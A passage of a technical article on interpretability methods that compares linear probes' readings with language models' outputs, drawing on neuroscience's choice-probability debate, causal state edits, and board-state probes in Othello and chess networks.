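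This further weakens their 73.9% result. Their probe read the last layer, from which the model computes its scores directly, and the prompt assigned only one other word. When the model chose the competing word, the right one could easily have come second, but the paper doesn't compare the probe with the model's second choice. The arithmetic study doesn't either. Its probes for the true digit became accurate at about the same depth as its probes for the model's own answer, so they too may have read a second choice that scored nearly as high as the first.

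The result for Python variables applies less well to names and tasks. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this with Pythia-1.4B and six names. In the fully trained model, the right task ranked second in only 43 of 193 errors, or 22%. If the model had ranked the other five listed tasks in random order, but above all unlisted ones, the figure would have been 20%. In a separate set of 400 trials, the model was wrong on 272, and the probe was right on 225 of those. In 147 of the 225, the model gave the right task a probability below 1/6, which is less than it would get from an even split among the six listed tasks. A close second place therefore can't explain most of these cases.

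The answer could still be recoverable from the scores, as it is in the two-answer example. To check, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on Pythia's final internal state and another on its 25 scores, then tested both on prompts with new wording. On the 193 errors, they could not detect a difference between the decoders. The state decoder's average loss was 0.007 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.162 lower to 0.179 higher. However, the test is weak evidence about which source contained more information, because both decoders were close to chance on these errors. The state decoder was right on 14.0% and the score decoder on 18.1%, while random guessing among the six listed tasks would give 16.7%. Ravulapalli and Chadha point to the new wording and the small training set, with 20 examples per task, as possible reasons.

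The 14.0% is also a reason to be cautious about the other figures. For the same fully trained network, the probe was right on 83% of errors in the set of 400 trials, where it could use its best layer, on 64% in the earlier test with eight names, and on 95% in a separate implementation by Ravulapalli and Chadha. The share of errors on which a probe is right evidently depends on the layer, the wording and the number of options as well as on the network.

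Some evidence suggests that probes can detect more than can be learned from output scores. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was right from its activity at the tokens that state the answer. For trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output scores. For mathematics problems, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. They conclude that a model may encode the right answer yet consistently generate a wrong one.

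The probe was trained on labeled answers, while the measures it was compared with were simple summaries, such as the lowest score in the answer. A fairer comparison would also train a classifier on the scores. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that even an untrained summary can be hard to beat. They predicted errors by checking whether the probe and the output disagreed, and weighted the result by the probe's confidence. Their method's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the gap between the model's top two scores. It was only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

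If the right answer did come second, calling it unused would be misleading, because the model computed a score for it and another answer scored higher. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to a small change along the direction that encodes the pairing, and found the response no weaker on wrong trials than on correct ones. This fits a competition between answers better than a readout that ignores the pairing.

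To claim that a network lost a fact before its output, a researcher should therefore compare the probe with both the network's second-ranked answer and a decoder trained on all the network's scores, using the same items the network got wrong. The case for such a loss is also weaker when the network must compute the fact than when the fact is written in the prompt. When Ravulapalli and Chadha ran real Python code and probed four models for the final value of a variable, the probes did no better on the models' errors than a random choice among the values present.

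### Sorting disagreements by confidence

Counting answers only as right or wrong also hides how sure each side was. *Cognitive Dissonance* addressed this in 2023 with two language models that are now old and small, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They answered questions with two options from three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true or false statements). The study recorded the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the probability that a linear probe gave to it. Cutoffs at one-third and two-thirds produce nine groups:

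| | Model confidently wrong | Model unsure | Model confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe unsure** | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

The paper took the word "deception" from earlier work and doesn't claim that the models intended anything. "Heterogeneity" means that the probe and the model do well on different questions.

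The paper charts each group's share without giving the numbers. According to the text, only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. In BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

Accuracy alone can't reveal this pattern. The difference between the probe's accuracy and the model's equals the share of questions only the probe got right minus the share only the model got right. For GPT-J, it was 0.7 percentage points on BoolQ, 4.5 on SciQ and 20.6 on CREAK. A difference of 0.7 points could mean that only the probe was right on 0.7% of questions and only the model on none, or that the shares were 20.7% and 20%. On SciQ, a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the model. The model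 must therefore have helped on some questions that the probe got wrong.

*Cognitive Dissonance* attributes most of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When calibration is good, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In a talk on the paper, co-author Stephen Casper attributed the better calibration to the labeled examples that only the probe had learned from. He added that a model trained on the same task beat probes that learned from the consistency of their answers instead of from labels.

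Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because with two options, making a model less confident doesn't change which answer it prefers unless it leans too far toward one of them. GPT-J may have had such a bias on CREAK. It judged 50.4% of the statements correctly, roughly what it would score by calling every statement true if half of them were true. Like the invented network's bias toward 0, such a bias would produce confident wrong answers that a trained probe could correct. These answers would count as "deception" even if the model's scores separated true statements from false ones. The paper warns that a better prompt would probably change the results, especially for CREAK.

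A researcher comparing errors can use the same grid, with cutoffs suited to the number of options. The "deception" group is the best place to look for facts that a network encodes but doesn't use in its output. When the probe's confidence is low, many of its right answers are close to guesses.

### Only the probe is wrong

The model is right about 80 people whom the probe places in the wrong decade. Such disagreement can be common. In one experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues altered the activity of eight models only on trials where the probe and the output disagreed. This turned 3% to 36% of right answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, so the probe must have been wrong on at least that share of the trials that model had got right.

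The probe may be too weak to read the fact, or the output may get the fact by a second route, from activity that the probe doesn't read. It's also possible that the output doesn't need the fact. For example, if the question is whether someone died before 1900, a model that encodes the 1860s instead of the 1870s will still answer correctly. Each explanation calls for a different measurement:

| Explanation | Further measurement | Result that would support it |
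|---|---|---|
| The probe is weak | Read the same activity with another kind of probe, or with one trained on more data | The new probe reads the right value |
| The output uses a second route | Probe other layers and tokens | The right value is there, while every kind of probe still reads the wrong value at the original place |
| The output doesn't need the fact | Ask a question whose answer depends on the exact value | The model answers wrongly, as the decoded value predicts |

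A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on its type. The arithmetic study tested its probes on additions within solutions that the model wrote in ordinary prose. At its best layer, a linear regression read the right digit 4.5% of the time, compared with 69% for a small neural network. The linear regression has to place the digits in order along a line, but in this model's deeper layers they form a rough circle. A logistic regression, which has a separate set of weights for each digit, was right 64% of the time, so avoiding this problem doesn't require a complicated probe.

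A probe can also become outdated. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one on a model that then received further training on coding tasks. The original probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of a probe retrained at each stage fell only to 79.2%, so retraining recovered about half the loss. A researcher who uses one probe on several versions of a network should check whether its errors remain after the probe is retrained on each version.

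The wrong value a probe returns can point to the cause of the disagreement. In a task where the contents of boxes change, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe recovered the original contents 54% to 87% of the time and the current contents at most 29% of the time. If a model answers correctly while the probe returns an earlier value, the probe has probably found an old copy, and the current value may be at another token.

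Finding the right value elsewhere doesn't prove that the output uses it. To find out, the researcher has to change one of the two states and see whether the output changes to match.

### What one item shows and what many show

When the probe is right and the output wrong on a single item, the researcher can't rule out a lucky guess. Suppose that on each wrong trial in the test by Ravulapalli and colleagues, the probe either reads the right task or picks one of the eight at random. If it can read the right task on a share s of these trials, its accuracy is

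s + (1 − s) / 8

An accuracy of 32.1% then gives s ≈ 22%, and about 30% of the probe's right answers are luck. That share is only about 8% for OPT-1.3B, where the probe was right on 65% of errors, and about half for Qwen2.5-3B, where it was right on 22%. Ravulapalli and colleagues accept that their average can't identify any single trial on which the model encoded the right task. The evidence for a single item is stronger if split-half probes agree on it with high confidence, if they still agree when the question is reworded, and if the right answer is not the network's second choice. Even then, the evidence shows only that the activity carries the right answer.

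The probe reads the right decade for 60 of the 100 people the model gets wrong. Unless the probe has learned to correct the model, those 60 errors probably arose after the layer it reads or in another part of the network. A false value at that layer can then explain at most about 40 of the 100 errors. Lucky guesses by the probe make this limit slightly too low, because the model may encode a false decade for a few of the 60.

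When only the probe is wrong about an item, researchers can conclude almost nothing about the network from that item without the further measurements. Together, though, such items can be used to estimate how often the probe misreads the network. In the decades example, the probe is wrong about 42 of the 120 obscure people the model gets right (35%), and about 38 of the 780 better-known people it gets right (5%). If the probe misreads at the same rates when the model is wrong, we would expect its own failures to produce about 29 co-errors (35% of 80 plus 5% of 20).

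That leaves about 11 of the 40 co-errors to be explained by a shared wrong state, up from 7 when the expected number was based on the probe's overall error rate. For some of the 80 people, the probe may have correctly read a false decade that the output ignored. If so, the probe misreads less often than these rates suggest, and more than 11 co-errors remain to be explained.

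## Testing whether the decoded error causes the wrong output

In the decades example, about 11 of the 40 co-errors still need a shared wrong state to explain them. Even on those items, the model's answer may not depend on the state the probe reads. The network may carry the same false decade in two places, and the readout may use only the copy the probe misses. The researcher can test this by changing the state the probe reads and seeing whether the output changes with it.

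### Correlated errors without a causal link

Suppose the fact is a quantity, such as a year. For each item, let x be the difference between the network's actual internal state and the state that would encode the true year. These deviations average zero over the items and have a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the probe reads the state along a direction p and the readout uses a direction r, their errors are

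e = pᵀx and d = rᵀx

The covariance of the two errors is the average of pᵀx · xᵀr, which equals pᵀΣr. Their variances are pᵀΣp and rᵀΣr, so their correlation is

corr(e, d) = pᵀΣr / √(pᵀΣp · rᵀΣr)

In practice, the probe and the readout also make errors of their own. If these are independent of x and of each other, with variances s_p² and s_r², they add to the denominator only:

corr(e, d) = pᵀΣr / √((pᵀΣp + s_p²) · (rᵀΣr + s_r²))

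Suppose a state has only two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The probe reads the first coordinate, so p = (1, 0), and the readout uses the second, so r = (0, 1). Without extra noise, the errors correlate at 0.8. With a noise variance of 0.25 on each side, they correlate at 0.64, which the correction for attenuation would restore to 0.8. Most researchers would call either figure a close match.

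Yet if the researcher moves the state a distance δ along p, the output changes by δ · rᵀp, which is zero. The correlation can still exist because it depends on pᵀΣr. The two coordinates might vary together because an earlier layer computed the wrong year and sent it to both. The network would then encode a false year, and the match would correctly indicate that the probe had not misread it. But the match would not show where the wrong answer comes from, because correcting the first coordinate would leave the answer wrong.

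Conversely, if p and Σ stay the same but r = (0.8, −1), then pᵀΣr = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the errors are uncorrelated even though each unit of change along p moves the output by 0.8.

### Choice probability

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem since the 1990s. Urai and Murphy (2016), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, describe the experiment that began the debate. In 1996, Britten and colleagues recorded neurons in area MT, a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex, while a macaque judged the main direction of a cloud of moving dots. The firing rates of single neurons predicted the monkey's decision even across repeats of an identical stimulus, which remove differences in difficulty more completely than any covariate could.

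The usual measure of this relation is *choice probability*, the probability that a neuron responds more strongly on a random trial ending in one choice than on one ending in the other. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's activity doesn't predict the choice. A neuron may have a high choice probability because it drives the decision, but two other causes can produce the same relation.

One is correlated noise. Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, restates and extends a formula that he and his colleagues published in 2013. The formula assumes that the brain adds up the responses of many sensory neurons, with weights w, and chooses according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. If Σ is the covariance of the neurons' noise and the animal makes both choices equally often, the choice probability of neuron k is approximately

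CP_k ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) · (Σw)_k / √(Σ_kk · wᵀΣw)

The last fraction is the earlier correlation formula, with w in place of r and a p that selects a single neuron. A neuron with zero weight can therefore have a high choice probability if its noise correlates with the noise of neurons that contribute to the decision. If its responses correlate at 0.2 with the weighted total, its choice probability will be about 0.59.

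The other cause is feedback from the decision. *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability* (Haefner, Berkes and Fiser, 2018) models an animal deciding which of two striped patterns a noisy image contains. As the animal comes to favor vertical stripes, feedback raises the activity of neurons that respond most to vertical stripes, even if the image contains no stripes. The activity of these neurons then predicts the choice partly because the emerging choice has changed it. In the model, this relation between activity and choice grows stronger during a trial.

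The pattern of choice probabilities across neurons may not distinguish between these explanations. According to *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, feedback should give the highest choice probabilities to the neurons most sensitive to the stimulus. The standard model without feedback makes the same prediction if the brain weights its neurons optimally.

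The timing of choice signals can help show whether they contribute to a decision, but the results are mixed. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that, in one monkey, choice signals in visual area V2 started early and stayed steady, as they would if sensory activity contributed to the decision. The signals in area V1 had a different time course, which suggested feedback.

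A more elaborate statistic doesn't solve the problem either. *MINT*, a toolbox for analyzing neural activity, includes intersection information, a measure that estimates how much of the stimulus information in neural activity informs behavior. The measure is calculated only from the joint probabilities of stimuli, activity and choices, so two neurons with the same joint probabilities get the same score even if the decision depends on only one of them.

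Silencing a brain area is a more direct test, and its results can contradict the correlations. In *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) examined data from macaques that judged which direction they were moving in. Neurons in area VIP predicted the monkeys' choices substantially better than neurons in area MSTd. But inactivating MSTd made the monkeys worse at the task, while inactivating VIP did not.

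The decision could still have used VIP, because the brain may rely more on other areas after it loses one. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also found that the data are consistent with the brain giving VIP either too little weight or too much, depending on how the noise is correlated.

A researcher who studies a language model can rule out feedback from the output to the probed state by reading that state before the model writes the first word of its answer. While the model computes a single token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so the output can't affect the layer that the probe reads. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a probe applied later may read a consequence of the answer. To deal with correlated deviations within the state, she has to intervene.

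### Correcting an error and creating one

On content matches, the researcher replaces the wrong value in the network's state with the right one and checks whether the output becomes correct. On items that the probe and the network both get right, she writes in a wrong value and checks whether the network makes the error that this value implies. Researchers have made such edits to the boards encoded by Othello networks.

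For a linear probe with weights p that reads a value ẑ from a state h, she can write in a new value v with

h′ = h + (v − ẑ) · p / ‖p‖²

To write in a year v, the researcher makes the smallest change to the model's state that makes the probe output v. Suppose a person died in 1880, but the probe dated the death to 1892 and the model to 1890. The researcher writes in 1880 and lets the model finish its computation from the altered state. If the answer depends on the decoded year, it should fall by about 12 years. She then takes someone whose death both the probe and the model correctly date to 1860, writes in 1872, and checks whether the model answers 1872. If the dependence holds, regressing the change in the answer on the change in the decoded year, over many people and written values, should give a slope close to 1.

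Creating errors is usually a better test than correcting them. The decades example has only 28 content matches, but the probe and the model are both right about 820 people, and the researcher can write several wrong decades into the network's state for each person. Correction is also unlikely to work on all 28 matches. The earlier estimates attributed between 11 and 20 errors to a shared false value, so the other matches are probably coincidences. In some of those, the network may already encode the right decade at this layer, and an edit based on the probe's misreading would make the state worse.

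Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, carried out an early version of the correction. They studied a recurrent language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "the dog chases" and "the dog chase". A noun between the subject and the verb can mislead the model if its number differs from the subject's. Probes trained to predict the verb's number were right about 90% of the time on sentences where the model chose the correct verb, but only 62% of the time on sentences where it chose the wrong one. (These figures are for the hidden activity of the model's second layer, averaged over positions in the sentence.)

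After the misleading noun, the probes' accuracy fell below 50% on the sentences the model got wrong. With two options, a probe that finds no information should be right about half the time, so an accuracy clearly below that suggests the state tends to carry the wrong number, which would be a content match, at least on average. Giulianelli and colleagues instead interpret the result as a loss of information.

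The probes already did worse on these sentences at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore used the probes to alter the model's state just after the subject, and report a large increase in the model's accuracy. This suggests that the model uses the information the probes decode. But an overall gain doesn't show that the corrected sentences were the ones for which the probe had decoded the wrong grammatical number.

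A researcher can also take part of the new state from another input instead of calculating it from the probe's weights. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests whether a model uses the year in a prompt to choose the tense of a verb. The experimenters ran the model on two prompts with different years. During the first run, they replaced one part of the state with the corresponding part from the second run, then checked whether the tense changed accordingly. To choose which part to replace, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses training to look for directions in the state that behave like a chosen variable. A single direction was enough at the last token of the year, in any layer from 4 to 22.

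DAS searches for directions that produce the desired result, so it might find some in any network. To check this, the experimenters ran the same search on a network with random weights and found nothing comparable.

### Narrow and broad edits

What a successful edit means depends on the edit chosen. In the two-coordinate example, moving the state along p = (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged. But when the first coordinate is 1 unit too high, the second is on average 0.8 units too high. Copying this whole pattern into the state moves it along (1, 0.8) and changes the output by 0.8. A researcher would make this kind of edit if she subtracted the average state for people who died in the 1880s from the average for those who died in the 1890s, then added the difference to the state.

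A successful broad edit shows that the output depends on something that changes together with the decoded value. This is enough to conclude that the network uses a false value at that layer. The researcher needs the narrow edit along p to conclude that the network uses the copy the probe reads. But a failed narrow edit may be uninformative, because a probe's weights depend on how the activity varies with the fact across the training data, not on how later layers respond to changes.

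In late layers, the probe may read the network's coming answer instead of the fact. Writing in a new value will then change the answer directly, and both parts of the test will still succeed. The researcher can check for this by asking another question that depends on the same fact. For example, she can write in a year of death 12 years later and ask how old the person was at death. The age should rise by 12 if the edited state encodes the year of death, but there is no reason for it to rise by that amount if the state encodes only the answer to the original question.

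### Controls for the intervention

Any disturbance can make an intervention look successful. On an item the network gets wrong, changing the output can't lower accuracy and will sometimes produce the right answer by luck, especially if that answer was the network's close second choice. The researcher should therefore repeat each edit many times along random directions, using the same number of directions as the real edit and moving the state the same distance. On items the network gets right, she should count only the error that the written value implies, since a large enough disturbance will cause errors of some kind.

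Random directions are a weak control, because most of them may have little effect on anything. A stricter control is the direction for another variable the network encodes, such as the person's place of birth. If moving the state along that direction corrects the year of death as often as moving it along the direction for year of death, the original edit's success has little to do with the decoded year.

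The third control uses items that the probe got right and the model got wrong. In the decades example, there are 60 such people. The state already seems to carry the right decade for them, so there is no false value to replace. The researcher can still push the state further toward the right decade, by the same distance as in the real corrections. Suppose the real edit corrects the output for 15 of the 28 content matches (54%) and the extra push corrects it for 32 of these 60 people (53%). Since the rates are almost equal, the edit probably works by strengthening the right answer rather than by removing a false one.

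The two parts of the test can give different results:

| Content matches become correct | The predicted errors appear | Likely explanation, if the controls have little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The output depends on the decoded value |
| Yes | No | The edit favors right answers, or other information in the network overrules the false value |
| No | Yes | The output can use this state, but these particular errors also have another cause |
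| No | No | The output doesn't use this state, or the edit was too small, too late or in the wrong place |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because the network may have copied the value to another token before the layer the researcher edits. She can repeat the edit at earlier layers, or at several layers and tokens at once, before concluding that the output doesn't use the state.

### A date direction that the answers did not need

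A study of date arithmetic shows that a probe's success at decoding information can be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models questions such as how many days there are between March 15 and June 22 (99). Most of their analysis concerns Gemma 2 2B, whose state at each layer has 2,304 coordinates. They trained a linear probe on layer 1 to read the day of the year. Since December 31 is next to January 1, the probe predicted the sine and cosine of the date's position on a circle. It explained about 98% of the variation.

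They then removed the probe's directions from the state. If the rows of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the state without them is

h′ = h − UᵀUh

The model normally answered 42% of the duration questions correctly. Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which is within the range for removing random directions. Fadnavis and colleagues also used a version of DAS to find four directions at the same layer whose removal would do the most damage. Removing these lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing four random directions lowered it by 0.04 percentage points on average.

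The damaging directions had a similar effect in three other models, with up to 9 billion parameters. In a test of single-digit addition on Gemma 2 2B, a probe decoded its target perfectly, but removing its direction did not reduce performance, while removing the four directions that DAS found reduced it by 68 points.

The first result is good evidence that the model didn't need the probe's directions at layer 1, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use an encoded date. The prompt states the dates in words, and removing the day of the year from the state doesn't remove every difference between "March" and "June", so later layers could still work out the date. LEACE, a method designed to remove everything a linear probe could use, didn't lower accuracy either, but later layers are not linear and could use what it leaves behind. Even in an untrained copy of Pythia 1.4B, another language model,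 a probe for the date explained 96% of the variation, so at an early layer such a probe may be reading little more than the words.

Where the edit is made also matters. According to the study's appendix, DAS removed directions at the "pre-token position", which seems to mean the token just before the answer. If Fadnavis and colleagues removed the probe's directions only there, it's less surprising that nothing happened, because by layer 1 the model has had little opportunity to move the dates to that token from the words that state them.

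### What the damaging directions do

The collapse to 0% is harder to interpret, because Fadnavis and colleagues chose the four directions by how much damage removing them causes. (The main text describes the search as minimizing the model's loss, which would make the removal harmless, but the appendix calls it "ablation-maximising", and the reported results fit that description.) A search for damage can find anything the model needs in order to answer, including information unrelated to a date's value. The year study, by contrast, searched for directions that would produce a particular change in tense.

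The kind of failure supports the same conclusion. With the four directions removed, none of the model's answers began with a number of days that the researchers could score, right or wrong. To interpret the directions, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a state into many simpler features. At layer 1, the features closest to the damaging directions responded to forms of the verb "to be", which Fadnavis and colleagues connect with the wording of duration questions. The directions may therefore help the model recognize what kind of answer the question requires.

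The random controls also failed to match the size of the change, although they removed the same number of directions. Removing the damaging directions took away about 19% of the state's length, compared with 4% for random directions and 3% for the probe's. Removing the four directions along which the state varied most caused a drop of 18.5 points, so some of the damage may come from the size of the change.

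Size can't be the whole explanation, because the damage was fairly specific to durations. Removing the four directions had no effect on 80 questions about sums or on 80 about the next number in a sequence. It lowered accuracy by 10 points on 80 questions about how many items remain after some are taken away. The directions matter for calculating durations, but we can't tell from the removal whether they encode the dates, the type of question or an intermediate result.

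Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the probe's directions and the damaging ones. It was about 88 degrees, but two unrelated pairs of directions in 2,304 dimensions would be expected to form an angle of

arccos √(2/2304) ≈ 88.3°

The probe's directions were therefore no closer to the damaging ones than expected by chance. Errors along the two sets of directions could still be related. In the two-coordinate example, p and r are at 90 degrees, yet the errors correlate at 0.8. The angle would show whether the errors are related only if the state's deviations were equally large in every direction and independent of one another.

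### Matching errors in the duration task

The study doesn't compare the probe's errors with the model's. It would be a good setting for doing so, because the model was wrong on about 190 of the 332 questions. The probe decodes both dates in a question, so one could compare the number of days between the decoded dates with the model's answer. If the probe decoded June 22 as July 22 and the model answered 129 instead of 99, that would be a content match.

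The probe is too imprecise to match small errors. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, a probe that explains 98% of the variation is typically off by about 6 days per date, and by about 8 days for the interval between two dates if the errors are independent. That imprecision would hide a two-day error in the network's answer, but not a month-long one.

If the large errors matched, the failed removal would be reason to suspect that the answers depend on another copy of the dates. If the probe read the right dates on most of the questions the model got wrong, the errors probably arose later, when the model turned the dates into a duration. To test whether the answer depends on the dates in the state, a researcher could change June 22 to July 22 in the state at the words that give the date, and see whether the model's answer rises from 99 to 129.

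## Board positions in Othello and chess

Matching a probe's errors to a network's is easier in board games than in date arithmetic. A researcher can replay the moves to find the true contents of every square, and linear probes can read those contents with over 99% accuracy. When the network makes an illegal move, the researcher can also work out which boards would have made it legal.

### What an illegal move implies

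Othello's board has eight rows of eight squares. A legal move traps opposing discs in a straight line, and these then change color. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divide illegal moves into three kinds, each of which implies something different about the board:

| Illegal move | What would have to be true for it to be legal |
|---|---|
| On an occupied square | The square is empty, and the move traps an opposing disc |
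| On an empty square, trapping nothing | Some discs in line with the square have the other color |
| Legal only for the opponent | It is the opponent's turn |

A move can be illegal for many more reasons in chess than in Othello, and the set of boards that would make it legal is often larger. Suppose a network playing as Black tries to move from e7 to e5 when e7 is empty. If nothing blocks the way, the move would be legal with a black pawn, rook or queen on e7, so three of the twelve possible wrong readings of that square count as a content match. If a king moves onto a square attacked by an enemy rook, the move would be legal on any board where the rook is missing or another piece blocks its line. A probe that reads squares as empty too often would match many errors of this kind by chance.

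### Othello-GPT and its edited boards

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain the low rates, because a version trained on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary test games.

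They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares, while small nonlinear ones misread as few as 1.7% in the version of the network trained on random games. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so the code for a black disc reverses each time the turn changes. A linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75.0% with "black", "white" and "empty".

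The failed linear probes made errors unrelated to the network's own. At 75% accuracy, a decoded board has about 16 wrong squares. If the network had relied on such boards, it would often have made illegal moves, but only about one in 10,000 of its moves was illegal. Comparing the two sets of errors would have suggested that the probe was at fault before anyone found the better labels.

Both groups also edited the board that the network encodes. Li and colleagues chose a disc and adjusted the network's activity until their nonlinear probe classified the disc as the other color. If the new board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59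 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10 by adding their probe's direction for the new contents at each layer.

These figures compare the edited network only with the unedited one. A stricter test would also move the activity along unrelated directions, but a random disturbance is unlikely to produce the legal moves of a specific different board. The edits are therefore strong evidence that Othello-GPT's moves depend on the board that the probes decode.

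Editing a single layer can fail. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's color at the fifth layer, but the probe at the next layer read the original color again. The network had apparently restored the color from information that the edit had not changed. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer.

None of this explains the illegal moves that Othello-GPT makes without an edit. The version trained on random games makes too few to compare easily. The championship version would make about 500 in 10,000 positions, and the best probes also misread more of its squares (9.4%). That fits the idea that false boards cause illegal moves, but a comparison between two networks doesn't show whether the probes' errors and the illegal moves occur in the same positions.

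### Why move number matters

Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board before the legal moves. They found the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's output weights to each layer and found the earliest one at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. The pattern was similar when they required the probe to be right on only 90% of the squares, or only on the squares that make the legal moves playable.

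One suggested explanation is that the network has a simpler method for late positions, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be playable. But it still uses its internal board in these positions, since edits after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore have more than one way to find a legal move, and a false board would cause an illegal move only when no other method corrects it.

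The probe also becomes less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the network fails to work out the late board or doesn't need to. Some of the drop may come from their labels. They describe treating black as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white as "mine" on even-numbered ones. But an Othello player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game records don't mark this. After a missed turn, these labels would be wrong for every disc on the board. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by replaying each game to determine whose turn it was.

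Cao and colleagues measured the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves and report that it rises to 7.1% by move 58. Their appendix defines this curve as cumulative, so it estimates the chance that a game has included an illegal move by that point, although their main text presents it as the probability for the next move. A constant risk of about 0.13% per move would also produce 7.1% over 57 moves, so the rise is not evidence that late moves are riskier than early ones. When the network generated 1,000 games by sampling from its probabilities, 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move, or roughly one illegal move in every 500.

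Move number is still a likely source of shared difficulty, because the probe gets worse late in the game and the network may too. Cao and colleagues call move number the strongest nuisance variable in their setting. In one experiment, they took 40 examples from each of 25 move numbers. A researcher matching errors could do the same, or use move number to define the groups in a permutation test.

### Deleting a chess piece

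In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the larger 99.8%. Using the "mine" and "yours" labels, he trained linear probes to identify which of 13 possible contents each square had. The probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights.

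Karvonen then looked for a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the network's activity. The list of moves stayed the same. He sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against both the real board and a board without the piece:

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
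| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The increase from about 41% to over 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the unedited network fails on the changed board mainly by moving the deleted piece. An edit that only discouraged the planned move would fix most of these failures without changing the encoded board.

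The illegal moves that the edit *caused* are better evidence. In the larger network, 14.6% of the moves made after the edit were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the board without the piece. At least 6.6% of all moves must therefore have been illegal on the real board but legal on the changed one, such as a queen moving to the square where the deleted pawn really stands. These moves are content matches with the false board that Karvonen wrote into the network. They make up at least 45% of the larger network's illegal moves (6.6 ÷ 14.6) and at least 47% of the smaller network's.

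### An attack on the probe

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) studied illegal moves made by unedited chess networks. They trained 24 networks, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per layer, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used.

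The researchers trained half the networks to predict the next move in the record, and half to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. For half of each group, they trained a linear board probe together with the network, so that training also changed the network to make the board easier to read. They call this a *joint probe*. For the other networks, they fitted a probe afterwards. All the probes read the last layer.

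In ordinary test games, the networks made legal moves 94.7% to almost 100% of the time. To find more errors, Balogh and Jelasity had each network play black against several automatic opponents. Every game began with ten moves from the training data, after which the opponent made only legal moves. The opponent won if the network made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. They ran 1,000 games for each pairing of network and opponent.

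One opponent always chose the legal move after which the probe's loss would be highest. If false boards cause illegal moves and the probe detects false boards, this opponent should win often. Against the network trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games, it won 54.1% of games, while an opponent that moved at random won 67.3%. An opponent that looked directly for positions where the network favored an illegal move won 97.2%. The random opponent also won more often than the probe-based one against the other 11 networks trained on random games.

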